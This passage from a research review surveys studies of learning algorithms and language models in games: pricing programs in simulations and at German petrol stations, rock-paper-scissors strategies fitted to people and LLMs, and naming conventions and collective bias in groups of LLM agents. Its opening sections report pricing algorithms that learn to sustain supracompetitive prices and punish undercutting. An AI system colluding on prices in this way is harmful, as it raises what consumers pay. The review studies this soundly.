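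In Conjeaud's model, each firm's owner chooses how much its memoryless Q-learning program explores. Competition between the owners weakens collusion but does not eliminate it. Both owners earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium of their game. In simulations, however, they chose more exploration than was good for their joint profits, because the program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable and can exploit the other for a time.

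Other learning methods give much less cause for concern. Bichler and colleagues studied bandit algorithms, which track how well each price has done but do not use the rival's past prices. They proved that a large group of these algorithms converge to the Nash price or one next to it in standard pricing games. Algorithms in this group almost never choose a price whose average profit has been clearly lower than another's. In their experiments, prices stayed high only when there were few sellers and they all used Q-learning or all used the same version of a method called UCB. UCB explores in a fixed order instead of at random, so identical copies tend to test the same prices at the same time. When sellers used different methods, prices soon fell to the Nash level.

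### German petrol stations

The best-known field study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. A national transparency scheme records the stations' prices in great detail, but not which stations use the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a summary of the study by coauthors Clark and Ershov, describes how the team inferred which ones do.

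The researchers looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests the software was spreading.

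Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology. This works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin through the software alone. If a brand revised its whole pricing policy at the same time, the estimate would include the effect of that revision too.

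Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The researchers then compared stations with and without local competitors, because better demand forecasting should raise margins at both, while weaker competition should raise them only at stations with competitors. Margins rose "only for non-monopoly stations" (quoted in Harrington 2024). In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors estimated increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted, so the pattern is better established than the exact size of the effect.

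This is good evidence that the software softened competition. Xu and Zhao still cite it in the August 2026 version of their paper as indirect evidence of algorithmic collusion, and Conjeaud mentions a 2022 study of Amazon sellers that found something similar.

### Why market data do not reveal the strategy

In markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to react to a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to a punishment strategy or to price matching. The data are consistent with both, because under either one a station that undercuts its rival soon faces a lower price from that rival. Distinguishing them would require forcing a price cut and tracking the response, as researchers do with frozen policies. Some increase in speed was to be expected, because a quick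 response is also one of the signs used to identify adopters. That does not explain the difference between responses to cuts and rises, which is interesting because the simulated programs lowered their prices after both.

The researchers also could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Harrington says one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If competitors share a vendor, its program could coordinate their prices using data from all of them, without learning by trial and error. In a related case against the software company RealPage, the US Department of Justice alleged that landlords coordinated rents through software that pooled their private data.

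Deployed pricing software probably does not work like the Q-learners in the simulations. Bichler and colleagues know of no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and it learns far too slowly to start from scratch in a real market. They cite a report that the average Amazon product changed price every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, the 2 million periods of the audit would take 38 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but the audited programs lost most of their coordination when they were paired with programs they had not trained with. Vendors say their software learns first from historical data on prices, sales and costs, and then from live results.

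Vendors also say that most customers let the software run without intervening. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), however, participants could choose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm, and fewer did so as they gained experience. Prices were higher at first in one of the two versions with an algorithm, but later fell in both because participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. The paper suggests that these results may understate the risk, since firms that expect an algorithm to be collusive and profitable would be more eager to use it.

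Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. The census would show whether margins rise when neighbours use different programs or only when they share one. If margins rise only with a shared program, the vendor would be a more likely cause than independent learning.

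## Rock-paper-scissors: programs fitted to people and to language models

Researchers could read the simulated pricing programs' strategies from their tables, but people and language models have no such tables. Researchers can instead find a short program that predicts a player's moves, then read that program. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for people and language models that had played rock-paper-scissors against the same opponents.

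### Fifteen scripted opponents

Each game lasted 300 rounds. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, playing each move with probability 1/3, and each wins a third of the rounds on average. To do reliably better, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

The opponents were simple bots, seven of which followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds. The simplest went from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, another copied the player's last move, and the most complex based its next move on its own last two moves and the result of the last round. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves and played whatever would beat the move they predicted. Brockbank and Vul point out in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* that people can avoid losing to such a bot only if they recognise how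 they are being predictable.

The human data came from an earlier study by the same two psychologists, in which 411 participants made 129,087 choices. Wang and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against each bot, or 90,000 choices per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 were leading models at the time. The fourth, GPT OSS 120B, is a smaller model that anyone can download. The models played in November and December 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

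People and models played similar games but were given different information. People saw both moves after each round and had to remember the earlier ones. The models received a written record of every earlier round and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People, however, knew that the bots' strategies were fixed, which the models' prompt did not mention.

### How the search finds a program

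Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs to improve their scores. They ran it separately for people and for each model:

1. The search starts from a template that gives each move the same probability.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads some earlier programs with their scores and proposes a change to one of them.
3. The system fits the new program's adjustable numbers, of which there are at most ten, to the recorded games.
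4. It scores the program on predictive fit and on simplicity, and the better programs become material for further changes.

The fit score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the program gave to the moves the player actually made. For example, a program that gave 0.6 to one actual move and 0.4 to the next scores √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. A program that always gives all three moves equal probability scores 1/3.

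The score for simplicity is the Halstead effort, a measure from software engineering of how hard code is to understand:

E = (η₁/2) × (N₂/η₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

N₁ is the number of operators in the program, such as + and =, and N₂ is the number of operands, the names and values they act on. η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of different operators and different operands. Not counting brackets, the line q = q + a × (r − q), which moves an estimate q towards a reward r, has four operators, all different, and five operands, three of them different. Its effort is 2 × 5/3 × 9 × log₂ 7 ≈ 84. Adding a second line of the same form, with two new names, doubles the length of the code and raises the effort to about 228, nearly three times as much.

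The most accurate programs are rarely the simplest, so Wang and colleagues considered only those on the Pareto frontier, where no other program is more accurate without being more complex, or simpler without being less accurate. From these they chose the simplest program whose fit was within 0.005 of the best. If the best program scored 0.510, for instance, they could choose a simpler one that scored 0.506 but not one that scored 0.500.

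The search used half of the games. Wang and colleagues kept the other half for comparing the finished programs.

### Who won

The three leading models won more often than people did. All players won far more than a third of their rounds against the simpler fixed bots, and none did much better than chance against the most complex one. The leading models' lead over people was widest against the two next most complex fixed bots, where people and GPT OSS 120B won about a third of the time and the leading models won clearly more. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the time, while the leading models won slightly more than a third.

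Much of the difference was in how quickly the players learned. The leading models came close to the best possible win rate sooner, but people ended at a similar level. GPT OSS 120B won less often as its games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not make good use of the game record as it grew longer.

### How well the programs predicted

For every group of players, the programs from the search predicted moves much better than the Nash equilibrium did. They also beat an extended version of a standard model from behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games. That model keeps separate estimates for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. In a 300-round game each history comes up fewer than four times on average, which may be one reason the model did worse. A neural network predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the programs did,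 but it was worse than the programs at predicting the leading language models.

Wang and colleagues then tested each program on the other players' moves. They refitted its adjustable numbers every time, so the test compares the structure of the programs and not their settings. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a summary of the study, gives the scores for predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Program found for | Score on Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves |
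|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.507 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.506 |
| People | 0.476 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.403 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.333 |

The programs fitted to the three leading models are almost interchangeable for predicting those models' moves. The program fitted to people predicts the models less well, and the models' programs predict people less well than people's own program does. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in predicting the models is modest. The program fitted to people still achieves about four fifths of the improvement that the models' programs achieve over assigning equal probabilities to every move.

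### What the programs contain

All five programs combine a table of values, which works much like the Q-tables of earlier sections, with an opponent model, a record of what the opponent tends to do.

| | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent model records | how often each move occurs | how often each move occurs | which move follows each move | which move follows each pair of moves |
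| Numbers in the opponent model | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Value of a move depends on | own last move and the opponent's recent moves | the move alone | both players' last moves | both players' last moves |
| Numbers in the value table | 27 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Also updates values of moves not made | no | yes | yes | yes |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the leading models probably won more because they maintain more complex models of their opponents. The bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors shows what the simplest opponent model misses. After nine rounds without a slip, it has played each move three times, so a plain count suggests that all three are equally likely next. Counting which move followed which gives a different picture:

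| Bot's move | Followed by rock | Followed by paper | Followed by scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Scissors | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bot has just played scissors, so the table predicts rock, and the player should choose paper.

The program for people gives recent moves more weight, which makes its count even less useful against this bot. After the bot plays scissors, the count leans towards scissors, so the best reply is rock, but the bot also plays rock next and the round is a tie. The same happens after rock and paper, however strongly the count favours recent moves. A player who relied on the count alone would tie about 90% of the rounds, yet people beat the simpler bots far more often than chance.

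People must therefore be using more than a count, and the program's value table shows how they could. In the published code, the weighted count also determines which table entries the program updates. If the latest move dominates the count, the program in effect keeps separate values for its own moves after the bot plays rock, paper or scissors. It can then learn that playing paper works well after the bot plays scissors, without predicting the bot's next move. Whether the fitted program works this way depends on how much weight it gives to the latest move.

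This agrees with Brockbank and Vul's findings from the original data. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), they report that people readily exploited patterns in how an opponent moved from one choice to the next, but had trouble with more complicated patterns. People therefore notice more than how often each move occurs, even though the program's opponent model is small.

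### Is the larger opponent model the reason for winning?

The leading models' advantage was largest against two bots that choose each move based on their last move and whether it won, lost or tied. A table of which move follows which combines wins, losses and ties. The value table can separate them because the two players' last moves determine the result. The program fitted to people has a value table of the same size.

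The opponent model could still help once a player is winning, because a bot that loses nearly every round keeps making the move it makes after a loss, a pattern the table can record. This explains less well how the player starts winning.

Another difference, which may matter as much, is that the leading models' programs also learn from moves they did not make. If a player chooses rock and the bot chooses paper, these programs lower the value of rock and raise the value of scissors, which would have won. The program fitted to people updates only the value of rock, so it needs more rounds to fill in the same table. This matches the human win rates, which rose more slowly but reached a similar level. The same difference mattered for pricing algorithms, which charged high prices when they learned only from the price they had chosen.

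Wang and colleagues checked how common each component was among the programs on the Pareto frontier. Most programs that fitted well had an opponent model, and nearly all had a value table. The search kept returning to these ideas, perhaps partly because research papers describing them were in Gemini 2.5 Flash's training data. Its instructions also told it to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and asked for models of human behaviour, even when the data came from language models. Wang and colleagues did not test how much each component contributes, which would require removing one at a time and refitting the program.

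### From predicting choices to explaining them

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide. For language models, the programs cannot be literally correct, because each program carries its tables from one round to the next. The researchers sent each round to the model as a separate request, so it kept nothing between rounds and had to work everything out again from the written record. The model might compute something equivalent to the tables each time. Testing this would require probes and interventions like those used on the Sokoban agent.

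As a further check, Wang and colleagues replayed the recorded games and let the programs choose each next move. The programs' win rates were close to those in the recorded games, especially against the fixed bots. But each program received the true history before every choice, so its mistakes could not build up as they would if it played all 300 rounds by itself.

The program for people also describes their average behaviour. Most participants played only one game, which is too little data to fit a program to each person. If half of them spotted a bot's pattern at once and the other half never did, the average would resemble that of a population of slow learners, even though nobody learned slowly.

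*Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) models the same human data with a language-model agent that proposes explanations of its opponent's strategy and tests them against the opponent's moves. The agent succeeded and failed against much the same bots as people did. When given descriptions of the bots' strategies, it beat six of the seven fixed bots in more than 80% of rounds. The researchers concluded that the hard part is thinking of the right explanation, not acting on it.

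This is another case of underdetermination, because people might gradually adjust the value they assign to each move or test one idea after another. A person's win rate should rise steadily if they adjust gradually, but jump suddenly if they find the right idea. Averaging over many people hides the jumps, so individual games would be better for telling the two explanations apart.

Rock-paper-scissors is also only one game, and a very familiar one. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) changed the payoffs and the names of the moves in this game and in the prisoner's dilemma to test whether models reason about a game or rely on memorised patterns. It found that the models had difficulty adjusting to changed incentives and to unfamiliar versions of the games.

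### When a player predicts but does not act

A fitted program may also lack something the player has. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played a coordination game with a scripted partner. The players earned points only if they chose the same option. One option gave GPT-4 10 points and the partner 7, and the other reversed these amounts. The partner alternated, as people often do. GPT-4 chose the option that gave it more points in all ten rounds, so it matched the partner in only five and earned 50 points. Alternating with the partner would have earned it 85.

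When the researchers asked GPT-4 to forecast the partner's next move, it nevertheless got the pattern right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only watching the game. A program fitted to GPT-4's own choices would need no opponent model, since it would only have to predict the same option every time. Similarly, people whose choices fit a simple program may have noticed a pattern and not used it.

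Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own made it alternate from round 5. When 195 people played against GPT-4, giving it the same instruction led them to coordinate more often and score higher in this game, and more of them believed they were playing with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, the instruction slightly increased joint cooperation but did not significantly change people's scores.

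GPT-4 also behaved in the prisoner's dilemma much like the grim trigger of earlier sections. When a partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It scored 90 points over the ten rounds, compared with the 72 it would have scored by forgiving the partner at once. But it started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, a hint that also makes people more forgiving.

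These results date from an earlier generation of models. The journal received the paper in December 2023, and the other models in it included Claude 2 and Llama 2. Such findings can go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues cite a ten-round rock-paper-scissors experiment in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people, but two years later the leading models beat people.

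### Are language models good stand-ins for people?

Researchers would like to use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants, but a model that plays better than people is less suitable for this. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested how well models predict 10,050 human decisions in repeated games, including 3,900 from the experiment by Akata and colleagues. It attributes part of the problem to alignment, the training that makes models helpful and well behaved. This training can push a model towards playing as people should rather than as they do.

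*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports more encouraging results. After calibration, its models matched how much groups of people cooperate in a range of games, without being told to play particular characters. The two findings are compatible, because little can be inferred about individual strategies from a group's average. The cooperation rate is 50% if half the players always cooperate and half always defect, but also if everyone tosses a coin. A model that matches the rate may still be wrong about what any individual will do after a partner defects.

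Memory is another obstacle to a fair comparison. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) had people and models play 150 rounds of an employer-employee game against the same algorithm, but showed the models only the last ten rounds, to roughly match human working memory. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models behave more like people when they can see the history of the game. Varying how much history the leading models see in rock-paper-scissors would show how much of their advantage came from the written record.

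People may also have an advantage over language models when an opponent changes strategy. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies and did at least as well as the best of them, including tit for tat, but people adapted faster when an opponent changed strategy mid-game. A long record of moves helps against an opponent that never changes, but much of it is out of date after a change. The bots in the rock-paper-scissors study kept the same strategy for all 300 rounds, so favouring recent moves, as the program for people does, had little chance to help. Switching a bot's rule halfway through would test whether people then catch up.

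## Naming conventions in groups of language models

In the naming game, two players both gain when they choose the same name, whichever name it is. Researchers use the game to study how a group can settle on a convention without a leader, a vote or any reward for agreeing as a group. Groups of language models usually do so, but researchers disagree about whether the convention arises from the models' interactions or from patterns of play learned from their training text.

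### How meetings in pairs can produce one shared name

The simplest version of the naming game has fixed rules and no language model. Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues introduced it in 2006 in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Each agent starts with an empty list of names for the same object. In each meeting, the speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

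With four agents, the game might go like this:

| Meeting | Speaker → listener | Name said | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | lum (new) | lum | lum | – | – |
| 2 | C → D | tek (new) | lum | lum | tek | tek |
| 3 | A → C | lum | lum | lum | tek, lum | tek |
| 4 | D → B | tek | lum | lum, tek | tek, lum | tek |
| 5 | C → B | lum | lum | lum | lum | tek |
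| 6 | B → D | lum | lum | lum | lum | tek, lum |
| 7 | A → D | lum | lum | lum | lum | lum |

The two names are equally common after meeting 4. In meeting 5, C happens to say "lum". If it had said "tek", both B and C would have kept only "tek", and the group would probably have settled on that name. Listeners recognise a common name more often, and each time they do, the speaker and listener both remove all other names from their lists.

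In large groups, many names circulate at first and then one takes over quickly. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* that the number of meetings needed to agree on one name grows as N^(3/2) when any of the N agents can meet any other. A group 100 times as large needs about 1,000 times as many meetings, or ten times as many per agent.

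### Groups of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced these simple agents with language models. A typical group had 24 agents running on the same model and choosing from ten single-letter names.

The prompt described a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, in which each player's goal was to maximise its own points. Both would gain 100 points if they picked the same name and lose 50 if they picked different ones. The prompt listed the names in a new random order each time, along with both players' choices in the agent's last five rounds. It did not mention a group or that the agent's partner kept changing.

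Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared one name by about round 15, while Llama 2 groups took longer. Llama 3 groups also converged with 200 agents and with 26 names to choose from. The 26-name result is weak evidence of how conventions emerge, because single agents already preferred the letter A to all others, and the groups settled on A.

### A preference that appears only in the group

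With just two names, Q and M, none of the four models had a statistically significant preference on its first move, when its memory was empty. Their groups still favoured M:

| Model | First moves that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Claude's 26 to 14 split is weak evidence of it, because 40 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The Llama results are far too lopsided to be chance.

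The choices of Llama 3.1 agents show where the bias comes from. After a success, an agent nearly always repeated the name, and after a failure it nearly always switched. Neither habit favours a letter, but the agents' third choices favoured M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.848. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, an agent chose Q with probability only 0.451. These probabilities would be equal if the letters made no difference. Over the eight most likely histories, the probability of choosing M averaged 0.563. As M became more common, more agents succeeded with it and kept it.

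Calling the individual agents unbiased is therefore slightly misleading, because they are unbiased on their first move but biased in how they respond to histories that arise only through play. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) supported this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by recording four models' choice probabilities for every possible memory and simulating groups from these tables. The simulated groups closely matched groups of live models, so the individual policies and the rules for how agents meet are enough to produce the group's preference.

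Across eleven pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed an individual preference and sometimes created one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

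### Overturning an established name

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started groups in full agreement on one name and had some members always use the other name. They looked for the smallest number of these committed agents that could convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
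| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. At the other extreme, 67% is no longer a minority.

The number also depends on the committed agents' positions in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the recorded choice tables to simulate networks of 10,000 agents in which a few had many more contacts than the rest. Committed agents typically had to make up 3% of the network if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

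### The same game with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, asked groups of 24, 48 and 96 people to name a picture of a face. Partners each earned 50 cents if they typed the same name and lost 25 cents if they didn't, the same two-to-one ratio of gain to loss as in the models' game. Participants did not know how many others were playing. When any participant could be paired with any other, every group settled on one name. The groups of 24 did so between rounds 20 and 22.

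The models seem faster, at about 15 rounds, but the rounds may not be comparable. The team's later papers count N meetings among N agents as a round, so each agent plays twice per round on average, whereas each person played once. If the first study counted the same way, the models needed about 30 plays each. People could also type any name, although a control experiment with ten fixed names gave much the same results.

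When people could meet only four fixed neighbours, no group agreed on a name within about 25 rounds, and the most popular name reached a third of the group on average. In the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, most groups with four contacts per agent converged, but they had up to 100,000 rounds. People might also agree on a name if they had more time.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested committed minorities in ten groups totalling 194 participants. When the minority made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the others were using its name at the end. When it made up 25% or more, between 72% and 100% were. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

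One model assumes that people choose the best reply to what they remember of recent rounds. With a memory of 9 to 13 rounds, it predicted 80% of the participants' choices. It also predicted a threshold near 25%, though Centola and colleagues stress that this figure is not universal.

Claude's 21% is close to the human threshold, but the language models' results ranged from 0 to 67%, so it is not surprising that one came close. The language models' memory was also limited to at most five rounds, and the best-reply model predicts a lower threshold for shorter memories.

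### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that these conventions may not be emergent. Their main objection is that the models' training text includes research on such games (data leakage), so the agents may be reproducing known results. They also object that after a success with one name, the code deletes the agent's other names, as in the rule-based game, which would make further successes with that name trivial.

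As evidence, they showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted convergence. GPT-4.1 gave all three answers but did not identify the game as the naming game.

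In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the deletion rule as a standard part of the game. Their original data provide a better defence. In the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q, every agent started with only Q in its memory. If the code had restricted the agents to that name, they could not have switched to M.

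Deletion matters much more in the study by De Nobili and colleagues, where the models only answer yes or no when given a name and fixed rules determine everything else. Even in this limited role, one model sometimes accepted names that were not on its list, while another often failed to accept names that were. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible, because the models were asked whether to add the name to the list, and an agent that took the question literally would say no if it already had the name.

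The reply makes several points about leakage.

When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked, every model they tested answered that it was playing against a single opponent. GPT-4.1's prediction of "global" convergence was also about two players. The models therefore recognise a two-player game, but this does not show that they can predict how a group will behave.

GPT-4.1 gave the textbook advice that rational players would keep the first name that worked. If agents did so, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. The group would also fail to agree if agents followed another obvious rule, repeating a name after a success and copying their partner after a failure. Under that rule, a Q player and an M player who meet swap names, so the number of agents using each name never changes. Agents need a different rule to reach agreement, such as choosing the name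 used by most of their recent partners. But that is also sensible advice that a model could have learned from text, so the failure of the two simpler rules does not rule out leakage.

**Committed minorities can change the name a group uses.** Sticking to the established name is optimal only while partners use it too, so an agent that keeps failing to match its partners has good reason to switch, whether or not it knows game theory. This counts against the reply's argument that agents following a known optimal strategy would stick to the established name.

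The best argument in the reply is that Llama 3.1 groups abandon a name that always works, even though the models' own advice was to repeat a successful choice.

**The favoured name depends on the model.** Research on coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q. In the follow-up by Flint and colleagues, groups choosing between "her" and "his" settled on "her" with two models and "his" with the other two, even though single agents hardly differed.

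**A model that recognises a game does not necessarily use that knowledge to play it.** The prompt may matter more than what the model remembers, though the reply concedes that this is hard to test. The Sokoban experiments raised the same problem, since a probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. Even among people, understanding a task may not speed up agreement. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) found that pairs given more information took longer to form a convention in a colour-matching game.

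| Observation | Would knowledge of coordination games predict it? |
|---|---|
| The group settles on one name | yes, if agents use the name most partners use |
| A large enough committed minority overturns it | yes, for the same reason |
| Groups favour M although first moves are even | no |
| Different models favour different names | no |
| A group abandons a name that always works | no, it would predict the opposite |

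The last three observations are evidence that the models do not merely repeat published findings. The behaviour could still depend on the training text, which may have given each model its own odd responses to particular names. The bias also appeared with pairs of random character strings, so it does not depend on familiar names.

### An experiment that could decide

In a decisive test, researchers would train two copies of a small model on the same text, except that one copy's text would contain nothing about coordination games or how conventions form. They would use Barrie and Törnberg's questions to check that this copy does not recognise the game, and then record how likely each copy is to choose each name after every possible history. With two names and a memory of five rounds, there are only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible histories. Researchers could then use the recorded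 probabilities to simulate groups of any size.

If groups of the filtered copy still agreed on a name and changed it at similar thresholds, leaked research would not be needed to explain the results. If only the unfiltered copy's groups did so, the leakage explanation would be right. Both copies would still have been trained on text about people greeting each other and naming their pets, so the test could not show whether the models' behaviour depends on what they learned about human life more generally.

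Disguising the game for existing models would take fewer resources, and researchers have rerun other simulations of human groups with the hints removed. But Barrie and Törnberg expect models to recognize the game under most disguises.

### The Flag Game: agreement when there is a right answer

In the naming game, agents succeed by agreeing on any name. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) study groups that can also agree on something false. The computer picks one of 28 flags and privately shows each agent a different sixteenth of the image as evidence. Some pieces identify the country, some suggest the wrong one, and some fit many countries.

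The agents then exchange guesses, which are their social input. In the main version, one agent at a time sends another its guess and a one-sentence reason, and the listener remembers the last eight messages. The experimenters can change one agent's piece of the flag or its memory while keeping everything else the same.

In one test, researchers kept an agent's piece fixed and filled its memory with varying numbers of false reports. When the piece clearly identified the country, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 stuck to the right answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it more often as the number of false reports grew.

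In another test, the experimenters gave a decisive piece of the German flag to one of eight agents. To predict which agent would help the group most, they multiplied how much the piece would improve that agent's own guess by how early its messages could reach the others. The two agents with the highest scores produced the largest improvements, of 75 and 63 percentage points. The rest of the ranking was less accurate, and each result came from a single game. In repeated runs where an eighth of the agents received decisive pieces, accuracy rose by about 40 points in groups of eight but only about 17 in groups of 128.

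The outcomes for groups of GPT-4o agents were as follows. The ranges show how the results vary with the definitions of consensus and polarisation. Polarisation here means a split between at least two well-supported answers.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

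To explain this pattern, Pavlova and Tanaka extend a theory from Tanaka's earlier *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), in which agents adopt names from each other's messages and chance alone can bring a group to agreement. They add agents whose evidence points clearly to the true country or to a rival. These agents never change their answer, while the rest copy the answers they receive, with a slight bias toward the correct one.

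If 29% of pieces point to the true country and 16% to the rival, a group of four has about a 25% chance (0.71⁴) of containing no agent with evidence for the truth, so small groups can easily agree on a wrong answer. In a group of 16, that chance is below 1%, but there is a 94% chance that at least one agent has evidence for the rival. Large groups almost always contain stubborn agents on both sides, so they tend to split.

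The theory reproduces the fall in wrong agreement and the rise in polarisation. The researchers measured how often the pieces of evidence favoured the rival, but they chose two other settings to match the observed trends, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction. The theory does less well on accuracy, the average share of agents who end with the right answer. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents in the experiments, but the theory predicts no peak with a fixed mix of evidence and a peak at 32 agents with the mix measured in each run.

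The theory also helps to explain why collective bias grows with group size. If nobody has evidence and n of N agents start with a name, its chance of winning is

(1 − e^(−hn)) / (1 − e^(−hN))

where e^h is how much more readily agents accept that name than the other. Suppose half the agents start with M and h is 0.3, so that they accept M 35% more readily. M then wins about 65% of the time in a group of four and 97% of the time in a group of 24. Language models do not simply copy each other, but the calculation shows how a modest preference in every agent can decide the outcome for a large group.

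### What this says about human conventions

Experimenters have watched people create a shared name through meetings in pairs, and the rule-based game had already shown that no central authority was needed. Agreement among language models adds little to either finding, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people.

Collective bias is a more useful result because it suggests something new to look for in people. Researchers could give human groups the same two names, check that people's first choices are evenly split, and see whether the groups still favour one name. They would need a lot of groups, since even 40 were too few to establish whether groups of Claude models have a collective bias.

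There is reason to expect collective bias to be weaker in people. Every agent in these experiments ran on the same model, so they all shared the same slight preferences, which added up. People in a group differ, and their preferences may partly cancel out. So far, the finding applies only to groups of identical language models. Experiments with groups that mix several models would show how much of the bias depends on the agents being identical, and would be a somewhat fairer comparison with people.

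## Simulations of human groups rerun with the hints removed

Agents in simulations other than the naming game may also recognise the experiment they are in. Language models now play voters, bargainers and gossips in studies of group behaviour, and many prompts also tell them how to behave. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for these and other problems in 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They then redesigned and reran five of the simulations, and the reported behaviour became weaker in four of them.

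Hints can also affect experiments with people. In 1959 Martin Orne reported an effect that appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

### Six requirements

The name PIMMUR stands for the six things the audit asks of a simulation.

| Requirement | A design that fails it | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile: agents differ in background, personality or role | identical agents with different names | 85.4% |
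| Interaction: agents respond to what other agents do | a single agent reads that ten others chose A | 92.6% |
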